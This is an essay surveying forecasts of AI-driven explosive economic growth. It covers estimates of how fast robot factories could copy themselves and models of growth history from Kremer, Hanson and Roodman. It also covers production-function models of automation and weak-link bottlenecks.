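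Hanson's factories copy themselves much faster than this because most of the capital they depend on belongs to somebody else. Suppose a shop has $1 million of machine tools and makes $4 million of similar tools a year. It copies its own tools in three months. But it also occupies a building and yard worth $2 million, and the mines, steel mills, power stations and roads that supply it hold another $5 million of capital. At $4 million of output a year, copying all $8 million of capital takes two years. Nobody can copy land, though Hanson thinks ems would have enormous room to grow before it ran short.

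### Forethought's estimate

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI first to direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. They expect robot factories that build more robot factories to come next, and eventually machines that build things at the scale of atoms. They estimate the doubling time of the first self-copying robots in two ways.

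The first method uses figures for all American manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note mistakenly gives these figures in billions, but the ratio is the same.) At that rate, manufacturing takes about two years to add as much value as its capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar think AI managers could cut this by a factor of two to four. After allowing for other costs, they settle on about a year or less. Their estimate includes the capital of factories, but not of the mines, power stations and roads outside manufacturing.

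The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average pace would do $240,000 of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But today's price reflects the cost of using existing factories. A population of robots that doubles every few months needs new factories just as fast, and a factory normally takes one to two years to build. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one to two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's cost.

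Elsewhere in the same note they write that the first doublings would probably take "a few years", so a year is best read as the fast end of their estimate. Production of robotic arms is growing much more slowly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts 2025 output at 570,000 robotic arms, doubling every eight years, and about 16,000 humanoid robots, doubling every six months from a tiny base. In the most comparable cases, wars sped up production growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times. People run these industries, so the figures don't refute a forecast about automated ones, but they do show how far the forecast is from anything factories have done.

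Davidson and Hadshar expect the doublings to speed up as robots get cheaper. In the industries they looked at, costs typically halve after production has doubled one to five times, and they assume that halving a robot's cost doubles the growth rate. They extend this to the point where 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth powers humanoid robots, about a billion times as many as exist now. Depending on the learning rate, the doubling time at that point would be a few days, a few hours or less than a second. The last result is unrealistic and mostly reflects how far they extended the learning curve. They instead take days or weeks as the shortest doubling time, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

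They name several limits on growth: building factories quickly costs more than building them slowly, some other kind of capital might get cheaper more slowly than robots do, and energy would eventually run short. They doubt that a shortage of raw materials would stop growth, since producers have found substitutes in past shortages.

### Counting the whole supply chain

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, addresses the boundary problem in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). US government tables list what each industry buys from every other and the equipment and buildings it holds. Binder used the tables for 398 industries and added about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power plants. He calculated which mix of industries would grow fastest if robots and computers did all the work and the industries reinvested everything they made.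 The table shows how the doubling time lengthens as he adds costs.

| Costs included so far | Years to double, plants running today's hours | Years to double, plants running day and night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Poorer mines and a switch away from fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays in building and installing | 1.5 | 1.2 |
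| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

So even with mines and roads included, the doubling time is nearer one year than six. This is partly because the economy reinvests all its output, and partly because the figure of three years of output describes an economy full of houses, shops and hospitals, while Binder's fastest-growing economy makes mostly what it needs to grow. Machinery rises from 1 to 17 percent of output and construction from 5 to 20 percent. He got similar results for most of the 18 rich countries he checked, with doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years before adding the cost of replacing workers.

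This is much better evidence than the machine shops because Binder includes suppliers. It still supports roughly yearly doubling at best with today's methods, not Hanson's month or week. The figure for clean power may also be optimistic. One version assumes four hours of battery storage for solar, and Binder agreed, replying to a reader under the same post, that four hours isn't enough.

### When labour is no longer scarce

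All these estimates apply today's output per unit of capital to an economy with unlimited workers. This is the problem of invariance again, and the estimates could be too high or too low.

Firms chose today's methods when labour was expensive, so they bought a lot of machinery to save on wages. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that robots and computers could do a worker's job for about 8 percent of the current wage. At that price, it would be profitable to use more labour per machine, much as factories did in 1947. He finds that the maximum growth rate implied by American production methods has more than halved since then, because firms replaced workers with capital. An automated economy could also do without offices and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. With these changes, his central estimate of the doubling time is four to eight months.

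He acknowledges that some of this goes far beyond the data. Economists have measured how firms swap workers for machines when wages change a little, and he applies those measurements to a fall in labour costs of more than 90 percent. The estimated savings on offices look much more reliable than the rest.

In the other direction, today's ratio includes output that workers help make but not the robots that would replace them, which are also capital. If each of the roughly 13 million American manufacturing workers needed a $100,000 robot, the sector's capital and copying time would both rise by about a quarter. Binder's estimates include this cost, though his robots are cheaper and each replaces several workers.

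The delay between producing a machine or building and putting it to work matters much more as growth speeds up. Suppose the delay is always three months, near what Binder thinks fast robot builders could achieve for structures. During the wait, an economy that doubles every year grows only 19 percent, while one that doubles every month grows eightfold. In the monthly case, the capital arriving today was made by an economy one-eighth the size, so each machine would have to produce its own value every five or six days. In American manufacturing now, that takes about two years. Monthly doubling needs new technology that builds things much faster, as well as unlimited workers.

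### Caplan's bottlenecks

Caplan rejected Hanson's growth forecast in a 2016 Econlib post. He wrote that the world economy "will never double in size annually, much less monthly", because of "too many political, economic, technological, and social bottlenecks". He named no particular bottleneck and left it to Hanson to provide extraordinary evidence. In a comment under the post, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what infrastructure could not be doubled in a year, however much technology advanced. But his argument relied on molecular nanotechnology, which is as speculative as the forecast he was defending.

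Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives a better estimate because he assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace workers. He argues that economies grow slowly today because there is no point in building factories that nobody can staff. Without that limit, he estimates, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. He says the first doubling would take several years, since today's economy makes few robots or machine tools, and electricity generation alone would need about four years to double.

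He also considers a case where people must still do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works if the remaining task needs more workers, but much less well if the task is slow for some other reason, such as a safety trial that must run for three years. Economists' formal models of bottlenecks depend heavily on how many tasks are like that. Chips may be another example. A reader of Binder's series doubted that extra spending could quickly expand an industry as complex as chipmaking. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, but that doesn't really settle how fast anyone can build chip plants.

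I find Caplan's political bottleneck harder to dismiss than his technological one.

Binder argues that a ban in one country would only move the factories to another, and that the profits would be so large that "someone would say yes". His production tables can't test this claim about how governments behave. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. A user who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

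Binder and Caplan also measure different things. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because prices would collapse as machines became plentiful. Factories could therefore double their output every year while GDP grew more slowly. One reader of his series asked who would be "buying a car every other day". Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. After that, growth at this speed would need buyers who wanted much more, and another reader suggested governments in an arms race.

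## Long-run growth history as a guide to the next jump

Binder's tables describe how fast today's industries could expand with unlimited labour. Other forecasters look at how the growth rate has changed since people lived by foraging. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, cites estimates that annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 percent around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Someone in 1400 who extrapolated from the previous thousand years would not have predicted the next tenfold rise. Forecasters disagree about whether these increases came from one continuously accelerating process or a few separate events.

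### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the rise in growth rates with two assumptions. The first is Malthus's idea that population grows until income falls back to its old level, so before modern times technology determined how many people the land could feed. The second is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, regardless of population size. Using an idea doesn't use it up, so everyone gains from each invention, and doubling the population doubles the rate at which technology improves.

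With *A* for the level of technology, *p* for population and *g* for how inventive each person is:

growth rate of *A* = *g* × *p*

Kremer takes output to be *A* times *p* to the power α, with the amount of land fixed and α around two-thirds. At that value, technology that is 1 percent better can feed 3 percent more people at the same income. Population therefore grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology:

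growth rate of *p* = *g* × *p* / (1 − α)

So a larger population grows at a proportionally faster rate. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. Economists call this hyperbolic growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumed they were joking. That date has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

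Kremer tested his equation on population estimates for 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Yearly population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the equation requires.

| Year | World population | Growth per year at 0.52 points per billion | Growth per year in Kremer's data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
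| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.002% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Multiplying population by a single constant roughly reproduces a 400-fold rise in the population growth rate, but this stops working around the end of the table. At today's population, it implies growth of more than 4 percent a year, while actual growth is about 1 percent.

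Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa) and from each other. If all these regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have pulled ahead. The table compares the regions around 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

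| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² | People per km² according to Kremer's equation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology also followed the order of land area. The Americas had cities and calendars, Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that the four surviving regions would fall into this order by chance 1 time in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

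This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that larger populations invent more, because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of how fast the ancient world grew. But it covers only five regions, which differed in much besides size, including climate and which plants and animals people could domesticate. The equation also puts the Americas' density about six times too low. To match the Old World, Kremer needed a *g* about six times the value he got from the world population data. So the comparison supports the general idea much better than it supports the exact equation.

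### Hanson's eras

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) treats the same history as a few eras, each with its own steady growth rate. Hanson took economist Brad DeLong's series of world output, replaced its oldest population figures with newer ones, and fitted an equation in which a new era can take over suddenly or gradually. The results here are from his May 2000 revision. He included animal brains because he thought the human economy could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a large enough brain.

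| What grew | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Foraging economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

To project the next era, Hanson assumed its speed-up would resemble one of these three. Dividing 6.3 years by 144, 152 or 246 gives a doubling time of 2.3, 2.1 or 1.3 weeks. To estimate the date, he assumed the economy grows by a similar factor in each era. The factors for the foraging and farming eras gave dates of 1976 and 1996, which had already passed when he wrote, and the factor for the growth of brains gave 2072. Another way of counting gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. He concluded that the jump would probably come within a century, if faster growth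 is possible at all. In the final version, Hanson (2000) put the next doubling time in days.

Three ratios are a tiny sample, and one of them compares an economy with animal brains. The forecast also depends heavily on which equation is fitted. Hanson tried a simpler equation that adds up four exponentials, and it gave a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. He then refitted both equations to data ending in 1900. The simpler one projected 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred equation projected 22-fold. He still preferred the latter because it fits the whole series slightly better.

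The preferred equation implies that world output should have grown 5 to 6 percent a year from 2000 to 2020, on the way to more than 11 percent. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 percent a year. Growth is therefore behind schedule even for the industrial era in his table, from which he calculated the next jump.

### Roodman's random histories

David Roodman, a researcher at what is now Coefficient Giving, went back to continuous acceleration and added luck. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, describes the work for general readers, and his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the mathematics. Leaving out a term for steady gains and losses such as depreciation, his equation is roughly

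growth rate of *y* = *s* × *y*^B + random shocks

where *y* is world output, *s* is a constant and the exponent *B* measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, growth is proportional to size, as in Kremer's equation for population. Using output from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. Any value above zero still leads to infinite output in finite time if nothing intervenes.

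Because of the random shocks, each run of the model produces a different history. A plague early in a run delays everything that comes after it. Roodman ran his fitted model 20 times from 10,000 BC. In one run output exploded before 3000 BC, and in others it hadn't exploded by AD 5000. In a larger set of 10,000 runs, real history stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles.

When he started the runs from actual output in 2019, output in the median run became infinite in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite was 1 in 10^69. He had hoped that the shocks would make infinite output possible but not nearly certain.

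Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, because the time new inventions take to spread is enough to prevent it. When his model included natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He takes this result as a sign that the world economy is unstable in both directions, and considers AI the most plausible route to an explosion.

He also checked where the model fails. When he fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated output in 1820, the real figure was higher than about 95 percent of the simulations. He got similar results for 1870 and 1913. Since 1990 the error has gone the other way, with four data points in a row lower than the model predicted. Random noise would rarely produce runs like these, which suggests that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern and that recent growth has fallen below it.

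Without shocks, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1 / (*B* × current growth rate). By this rough calculation, an explosion in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019, almost twice the actual rate. The actual rate would put the explosion in about 2069. Roodman's equation calculates growth from the size of the economy, so several decades of slow growth do little to delay its forecast.

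### Where the early numbers come from

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman agree that growth has accelerated, but they aren't confirming each other independently, because they largely used the same data. Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. DeLong (1998) converted population estimates like these into output, using a relation between population growth and income that he had observed in much later data, and Hanson used DeLong's series. Roodman's series starts with the same 4 million people, each producing $400 a year.

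The atlas draws on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses for the later centuries, and on archaeology and anthropology for the period before 200 BC. McEvedy and Jones wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reports that Kremer's estimates from 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book decades older than Kremer's article.

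Kremer had already argued that random errors in the data would tend to hide his result, because underestimating a population makes its later growth look too fast. He also found the same relation in three other sets of estimates. The main worry, though, is that historians may fill gaps with their own idea of how populations grow, an idea that different historians may well share. Kremer considered this too, and argued that McEvedy and Jones seemed to believe in sudden surges after major inventions, which would bias their estimates against his model.

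Kremer's evidence that growth was accelerating before the Industrial Revolution depends heavily on his estimate of the population in the year 1. He compares population growth of 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 with 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. If the population in the year 1 was 255 million, one and a half times his estimate, the two rates become 0.042 and 0.047 percent, and the acceleration almost disappears. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who favours the continuous view, conceded in a comment under Garfinkel's essay that the real error could easily be larger than that.

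### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

Even if bad data show the right overall shape, a few jumps in the growth rate can look like steady acceleration. Suppose a population grows 0.05 percent a year until 1750 and 1 percent a year afterwards. Its growth rate never depends on its size, but a regression over the whole period would show larger populations growing faster, because nearly all the large populations come after 1750. To tell a jump from steady acceleration, a researcher needs to look at the period before the jump. When Garfinkel fitted an equation like Kremer's to the population data up to 1700, his estimate of the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean ordinary exponential growth.

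Garfinkel thinks the Industrial Revolution may have been a one-off transition, something like a phase change. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which expanding trade raised English wages, and high wages combined with cheap coal made it worth inventing labour-saving machines. In this account, literacy, numeracy and research then rose along with industry. This could have happened without a long acceleration beforehand. Garfinkel also looked at studies that estimate ancient populations by counting radiocarbon-dated remains. These studies often show a surge when a region took up intensive farming, though he gave about a one in three chance that such data can't settle the question at all.

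Christiano replied that a model with several eras has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He added that growth rose over several centuries after 1500, which fits badly with a sharp break, and that a list of differences between farming and industrial societies doesn't explain why they would all have changed together. Garfinkel answered that people can believe they did change together without knowing why. He rated the two views as at least comparably plausible. In *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, Karnofsky still leans towards acceleration but calls the fit ambiguous.

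Garfinkel is right that the data from before 1700 can't settle whether growth accelerated continuously or in a series of eras. The answer matters less for whether growth will jump again than for when. Roodman accepted in the same discussion that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that these may all be in the past, but noted that Hanson's episodes also lead to an enormous speed-up. On the continuous view, growth should already be accelerating. If history is a series of eras, the current rate might continue for some time before a much faster era begins, as AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains. DeLong, whose output series Hanson used, wrote in a 2013 post, *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, that people may never again see so profound a change happen so quickly.

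### Why the acceleration stopped

Davidson cites two tenfold increases in economic growth, the first over about 6,400 years and the second over about 500. If the time needed for the next tenfold increase had shrunk by the same proportion, growth would have reached 30 percent a year around the 1940s. It has never come close to that, and growth per person in the richest countries has stayed near 2 percent.

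Davidson's explanation is that the loop broke when extra output stopped leading to extra people. Until then, more ideas had led to more output, more output had fed more people, and more people had produced more ideas. From about 1880, richer families in the leading economies started having fewer children, though extra output still paid for machines and research. World population growth peaked later, at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, according to Roodman.

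Kremer had predicted something like this in a fuller version of his model. When technology improves slowly, population keeps pace and incomes hardly change. As it improves faster, births can't keep up, so incomes rise, and above some income people choose smaller families.

Kremer's fuller equation also lets new ideas become harder or easier to find as technology advances. The yearly addition to technology is proportional to *p*^ψ × *A*^φ. With ψ at 6/5 and φ at 2/5, the equation gives growth proportional to population under Malthusian conditions, and steady technical progress of 2 percent a year when population grows at 1 percent. The same equation can therefore produce acceleration or steady growth, depending on whether higher income raises population. But Kremer chose the two values to match these two facts, so the match doesn't test the equation.

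American history doesn't fit this explanation well. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing steadily. One answer is that the number of researchers matters more than the number of people. Davidson notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the past 80 years while income growth stayed constant. On that account, steady growth has depended on adding more researchers each year than the year before, and it should slow as populations stop growing. Davidson considers stagnation this century highly plausible for this reason.

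### From people to machines

AI could repair the broken link if output could buy workers again. In Davidson's version of the loop, more ideas lead to more output, more output pays for more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. Hanson's ems would play the same role as the AI systems. Davidson argues that because the old loop produced accelerating growth, people should expect the new one to do so by default. The new loop requires AI that can replace people very effectively in both production and research, and the historical record provides no evidence about whether AI can do that.

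To forecast growth in the near future, Davidson puts more weight on the last 150 years than on the 10,000-year record, because the data are more recent and much better. The further ahead he looks, the more weight he gives to the longer record. From the data alone, he would neither rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expect it. After considering theory and objections, he calls it "plausible but far from certain".

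Weighting the growth records by how far ahead one is forecasting makes less sense if one accepts Davidson's own explanation of why growth accelerated, though it is reasonable for someone with no explanation. If acceleration depended on higher income leading to more people, the long record describes an economy with a working feedback loop, which the last century's economy lacked. The weight on each record should then depend on how likely AI is to restore that loop. The long record won't be more relevant in 2090 if nobody has built such AI by then.

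Some links in the new loop are also much better supported than others. Output can almost certainly pay for more machines, since companies already spend their revenue on chips and data centres. There is also very strong evidence that better technology raises output. The link from more AI systems to more ideas is doubtful. Here the forecast relies on an analogy with human populations, and the best evidence that more people produce more ideas is a ranking of five regions and a set of population estimates that are partly guesswork.

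The analogy could overstate or understate how much AI copies would add to technical progress. Kremer's inventors were different people in different places, each with their own chance of a lucky discovery. A million copies of one AI system might mostly have the same idea, so the millionth copy would add much less than the millionth person did. But most people in Kremer's data were farmers with little schooling and no time for research, while every copy of a capable AI could work on research all day. Population history can't show which effect is larger. Better evidence comes from studies of how research effort has turned into technical progress in particular fields, a relation economists call the idea-production function.

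## Growth models in which machines replace labour

The loop Davidson describes restarts only if machines can replace people in production as well as in research. In economists' models of that case, the outcome depends mostly on how easily one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another, and on how quickly machines take over the work.

### The production function

A production function is an equation that gives an economy's output from its inputs. Economists studying automation mostly use one with a constant elasticity of substitution, which they call a CES function. With *K* for machines, *L* for workers and σ for the elasticity between them, it is

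*Y* = [*a* × *K*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and *a* sets how much machines count relative to workers. Take an economy with one unit of each and *a* at one half, so that workers earn half the income. Now give it 100 times as many machines and no extra workers.

| Elasticity σ | Output rises | Labour's share of income | Wages rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 99% | 3.9 times |
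| 1 | 10 times | 50% | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 9% | 5.5 times |
| Perfect substitutes | 50 times | 1% | not at all |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 0.5, even an infinite number of machines would only double output, because a machine is nearly useless without a worker. At exactly 1, the equation simplifies to the Cobb-Douglas function, in which labour's share of income never changes. Above 1, machines can drive growth on their own.

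### When machines can do all the work

Trammell and Korinek's 2026 review in the *Annual Review of Economics* begins with the case in which machines are perfect substitutes for labour. Output is *A* × *K* + *B* × *L*, where *A* is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Reinvestment alone keeps the economy growing, as in the factory arithmetic above. If engineers also keep improving *A*, growth speeds up, so the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next.

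Wages are harder to predict. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, both groups gain from trade and existing workers' total pay rises, although workers in the jobs robots do best may earn less.

But better robots can also lower wages by attracting investment that would have paid for workers' tools. In one of the review's models, an investor can buy either a robot that works alone or equipment for a person to use. If equipment earns a third of the income in the human part of the economy, wages fall unless productivity there grows at least half as fast as the robots improve.

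Land and other natural resources make things worse for workers, who have to share them with the growing population of machines. Suppose resources keep 5 percent of income and technical progress improves only the machines. The condition that Trammell and Korinek derive then implies that wages rise if the elasticity between machines and workers is below 20, and fall if it is higher. Their main results for automated production, assuming that technology keeps improving, are:

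| How machines replace workers | Growth | Labour's share | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well but imperfectly | keeps accelerating | falls towards zero | rise fast |
| Perfectly | keeps accelerating | falls towards zero | stagnate |
| Well at making machines; Cobb-Douglas in consumer goods | keeps accelerating | uncertain | rise fast |
| Well but imperfectly, with limited resources | higher but steady | falls towards zero | uncertain |
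| Perfectly, with limited resources | higher but steady | falls towards zero | fall towards zero |

Growth rises in every row. Labour's share collapses in every row except the third, which requires an elasticity of exactly 1 in consumer goods, a case Trammell and Korinek set aside as too special. The wage results differ across rows, so any forecast of wages after full automation relies on assumptions that can't be tested with current data.

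The models' agreement about growth is weaker evidence than it seems because they share most of their assumptions, including competitive markets and continued saving. It shows that, under many versions of the equations, the conclusion follows from the premise that machines replace labour, but it isn't independent evidence that the conclusion will come true.

Trammell and Korinek also argue that full automation doesn't require a sudden leap in AI. Suppose a robot that can do everything a worker does costs $1 million, and equipment earns a third of income. In one of their models, firms start buying these robots once capital per worker reaches $500,000, because wages are then high enough to make the robots worth buying. If capital per worker is $250,000 today and grows 2 percent a year, that happens in 35 years, even if robots never get any cheaper.

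Technology has always created new jobs, as people often object, and the review accepts that full automation may be further away than one would guess from how many of today's tasks AI can do. But people have a finite set of abilities, and a machine that had all of them could do the new jobs too.

### Weak links

Those results describe an economy in which automation is complete or nearly complete. In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied the transition to such an economy by treating output as a combination of many tasks, from harvesting to bookkeeping. In their model, a machine can fully replace a person at any task it can do, but the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. The elasticity σ here measures how easily the output of one task replaces the output of another, rather than how easily machines replace workers.

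Suppose that tasks accounting for a share *s* of all spending become free, and that the workers who did them move to the remaining tasks. Output is then multiplied by

(1 − *s*)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5 and 90 percent of tasks become free, all the workers move into the remaining tenth and raise its output tenfold. The economy also uses so much of the free tasks that each unit of final output needs only a tenth as much of the scarce ones. Together, the two gains raise final output a hundredfold. If the displaced workers did not move into the remaining tasks, only the second gain would remain, and final output would rise tenfold.

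| Elasticity between tasks | Half of tasks free | 90% of tasks free | 90% free, but no workers move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (a fixed recipe) | 2 times | 10 times | no gain |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 16 times | 10,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.9 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times | 1 billion times |

It is hard to give a single answer to how much partial automation is worth, because estimates of σ in the economics literature cover most of the table's range. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.75 increases the gain from 27-fold to 10,000-fold. At σ = 1, making any task free would make output infinite.

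Bottlenecks of this kind don't rule out very fast growth. A 27-fold gain over 30 years is 11.6 percent a year, and a 100-fold gain is 16.6 percent. The 100-fold gain is only 4.7 percent a year if it takes a century. Either gain happens only once, so after machines do everything they can, growth falls back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work.

The model also explains why two centuries of automation have coincided with steady growth. If machines are plentiful and σ is 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year gives about 2 percent annual growth. Growth of 30 percent would require automating about 12 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

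Corn is an example of why progress in one task matters less and less. *On not feeling the AGI* quotes Benjamin Jones on an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine in 2018. Corn became far cheaper, so people now spend a smaller share of their income on it, and another tenfold improvement in combines would barely affect GDP.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that weak links can keep the gains from AI small. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, and if AI did all of it for free, output would rise by only about 2 percent at σ = 0.5. They value cognitive work at a third of GDP and calculate that making all of it free would raise output by a little under 20 percent at σ = 0.3.

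These calculations hold the output of every other task fixed, which amounts to assuming that the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces never do other work. If they did move to other work, and that work also got the extra machines it needed, the gain from free cognitive work would be about 80 percent instead of 20. Over a decade, the gain would probably fall between these figures, because it takes time for an accountant to become an electrician. Over several decades, holding the other tasks fixed makes little sense.

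### Where the elasticity comes from

Korinek and colleagues set σ, the elasticity of substitution, at 0.5 in their scenarios for the Anthropic Institute. They took the value from a 2022 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who had relied on Anders Humlum's 2019 estimate of substitution between three broad groups of occupations. Korinek and colleagues apply his number to single pieces of work, so in their model a contract review by AI and one by a lawyer are poor substitutes for each other.

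This extrapolates a long way from one estimate. A firm can't easily replace its factory workers with managers, but a client who can have a machine review a contract may well not want a person to review it too. Korinek and colleagues cite work on occupations by Burstein, Morales and Vogel as an example of an estimate above 1.

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks and argue for it differently. One review of studies of the elasticity between machines and workers finds an average of 0.3, and two more recent papers find 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5. When workers become expensive, firms can automate more tasks as well as shift spending between tasks, so the elasticity between machines and workers should be higher than the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the published estimates as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks.

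They also check whether computing easily replaces other inputs. A computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing replaced other inputs easily, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as its price fell. The share of American business income that pays for computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. That fits an elasticity of substitution below 1. It is the best evidence for weak links in their paper because the fall in price was enormous, much closer to what AI forecasts involve than the price changes in most studies.

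Still, computers got cheaper at tasks that computers could already do. The forecast concerns machines that can do new ones.

### Does past substitution measure future substitution?

Forecasts of transformative AI can't assume that the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers stays constant, because Trammell and Korinek define transformative AI by a change in it. From a century of estimates below 1, a forecaster can learn where the economy is starting from but very little about where AI will take it.

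The elasticity of substitution between tasks is more likely to stay stable, because it reflects what customers want and how the parts of a product fit together. Neither changes merely because a machine does the work. A hospital, for example, needs both diagnoses and nursing, whether people or machines provide them. This elasticity is therefore close to the kind of relation Lucas wanted economists to build on.

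But even this number may depend on how long people have to adapt and how far prices fall. Trammell and Korinek point to studies finding that energy is hard to replace in the short run and much easier to replace over longer periods. If diagnosis became free while nursing stayed expensive, hospitals and patients would presumably reorganise around catching illness early, which would reduce the need for nursing. Studies of modest price changes would not have detected that effect. An elasticity of 0.3 or 0.5 seems reasonable for a few years but is more likely to be too low for a few decades, though the long-run elasticity could still be below 1.

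*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take weak links. That is true, but the speed of automation matters at least as much, as the simulations below show.

### Simulations of the speed of automation

Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast machines have taken over work by asking an OpenAI chatbot to list the tasks in each industry and mark which ones machines did in each decade. They estimate that American business has automated about 1.7 percent of its remaining human tasks each year since 1950, and that the computer industry has automated 4.2 percent a year since 1987. They also calculated that at least 87 percent of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after that year and had only improved the machines they had.

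This history depends heavily on the chatbot's answers. In the main estimate, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If the true automation rate was half the chatbot's figure, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

In Jones and Tonetti's projections, automation and research speed each other up. If AI continues the historical pattern, American growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. In both cases growth accelerates slowly for decades, because the tasks that people still do hold back the rest of the economy.

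In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor interprets the faster case as implying growth of 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because they think automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

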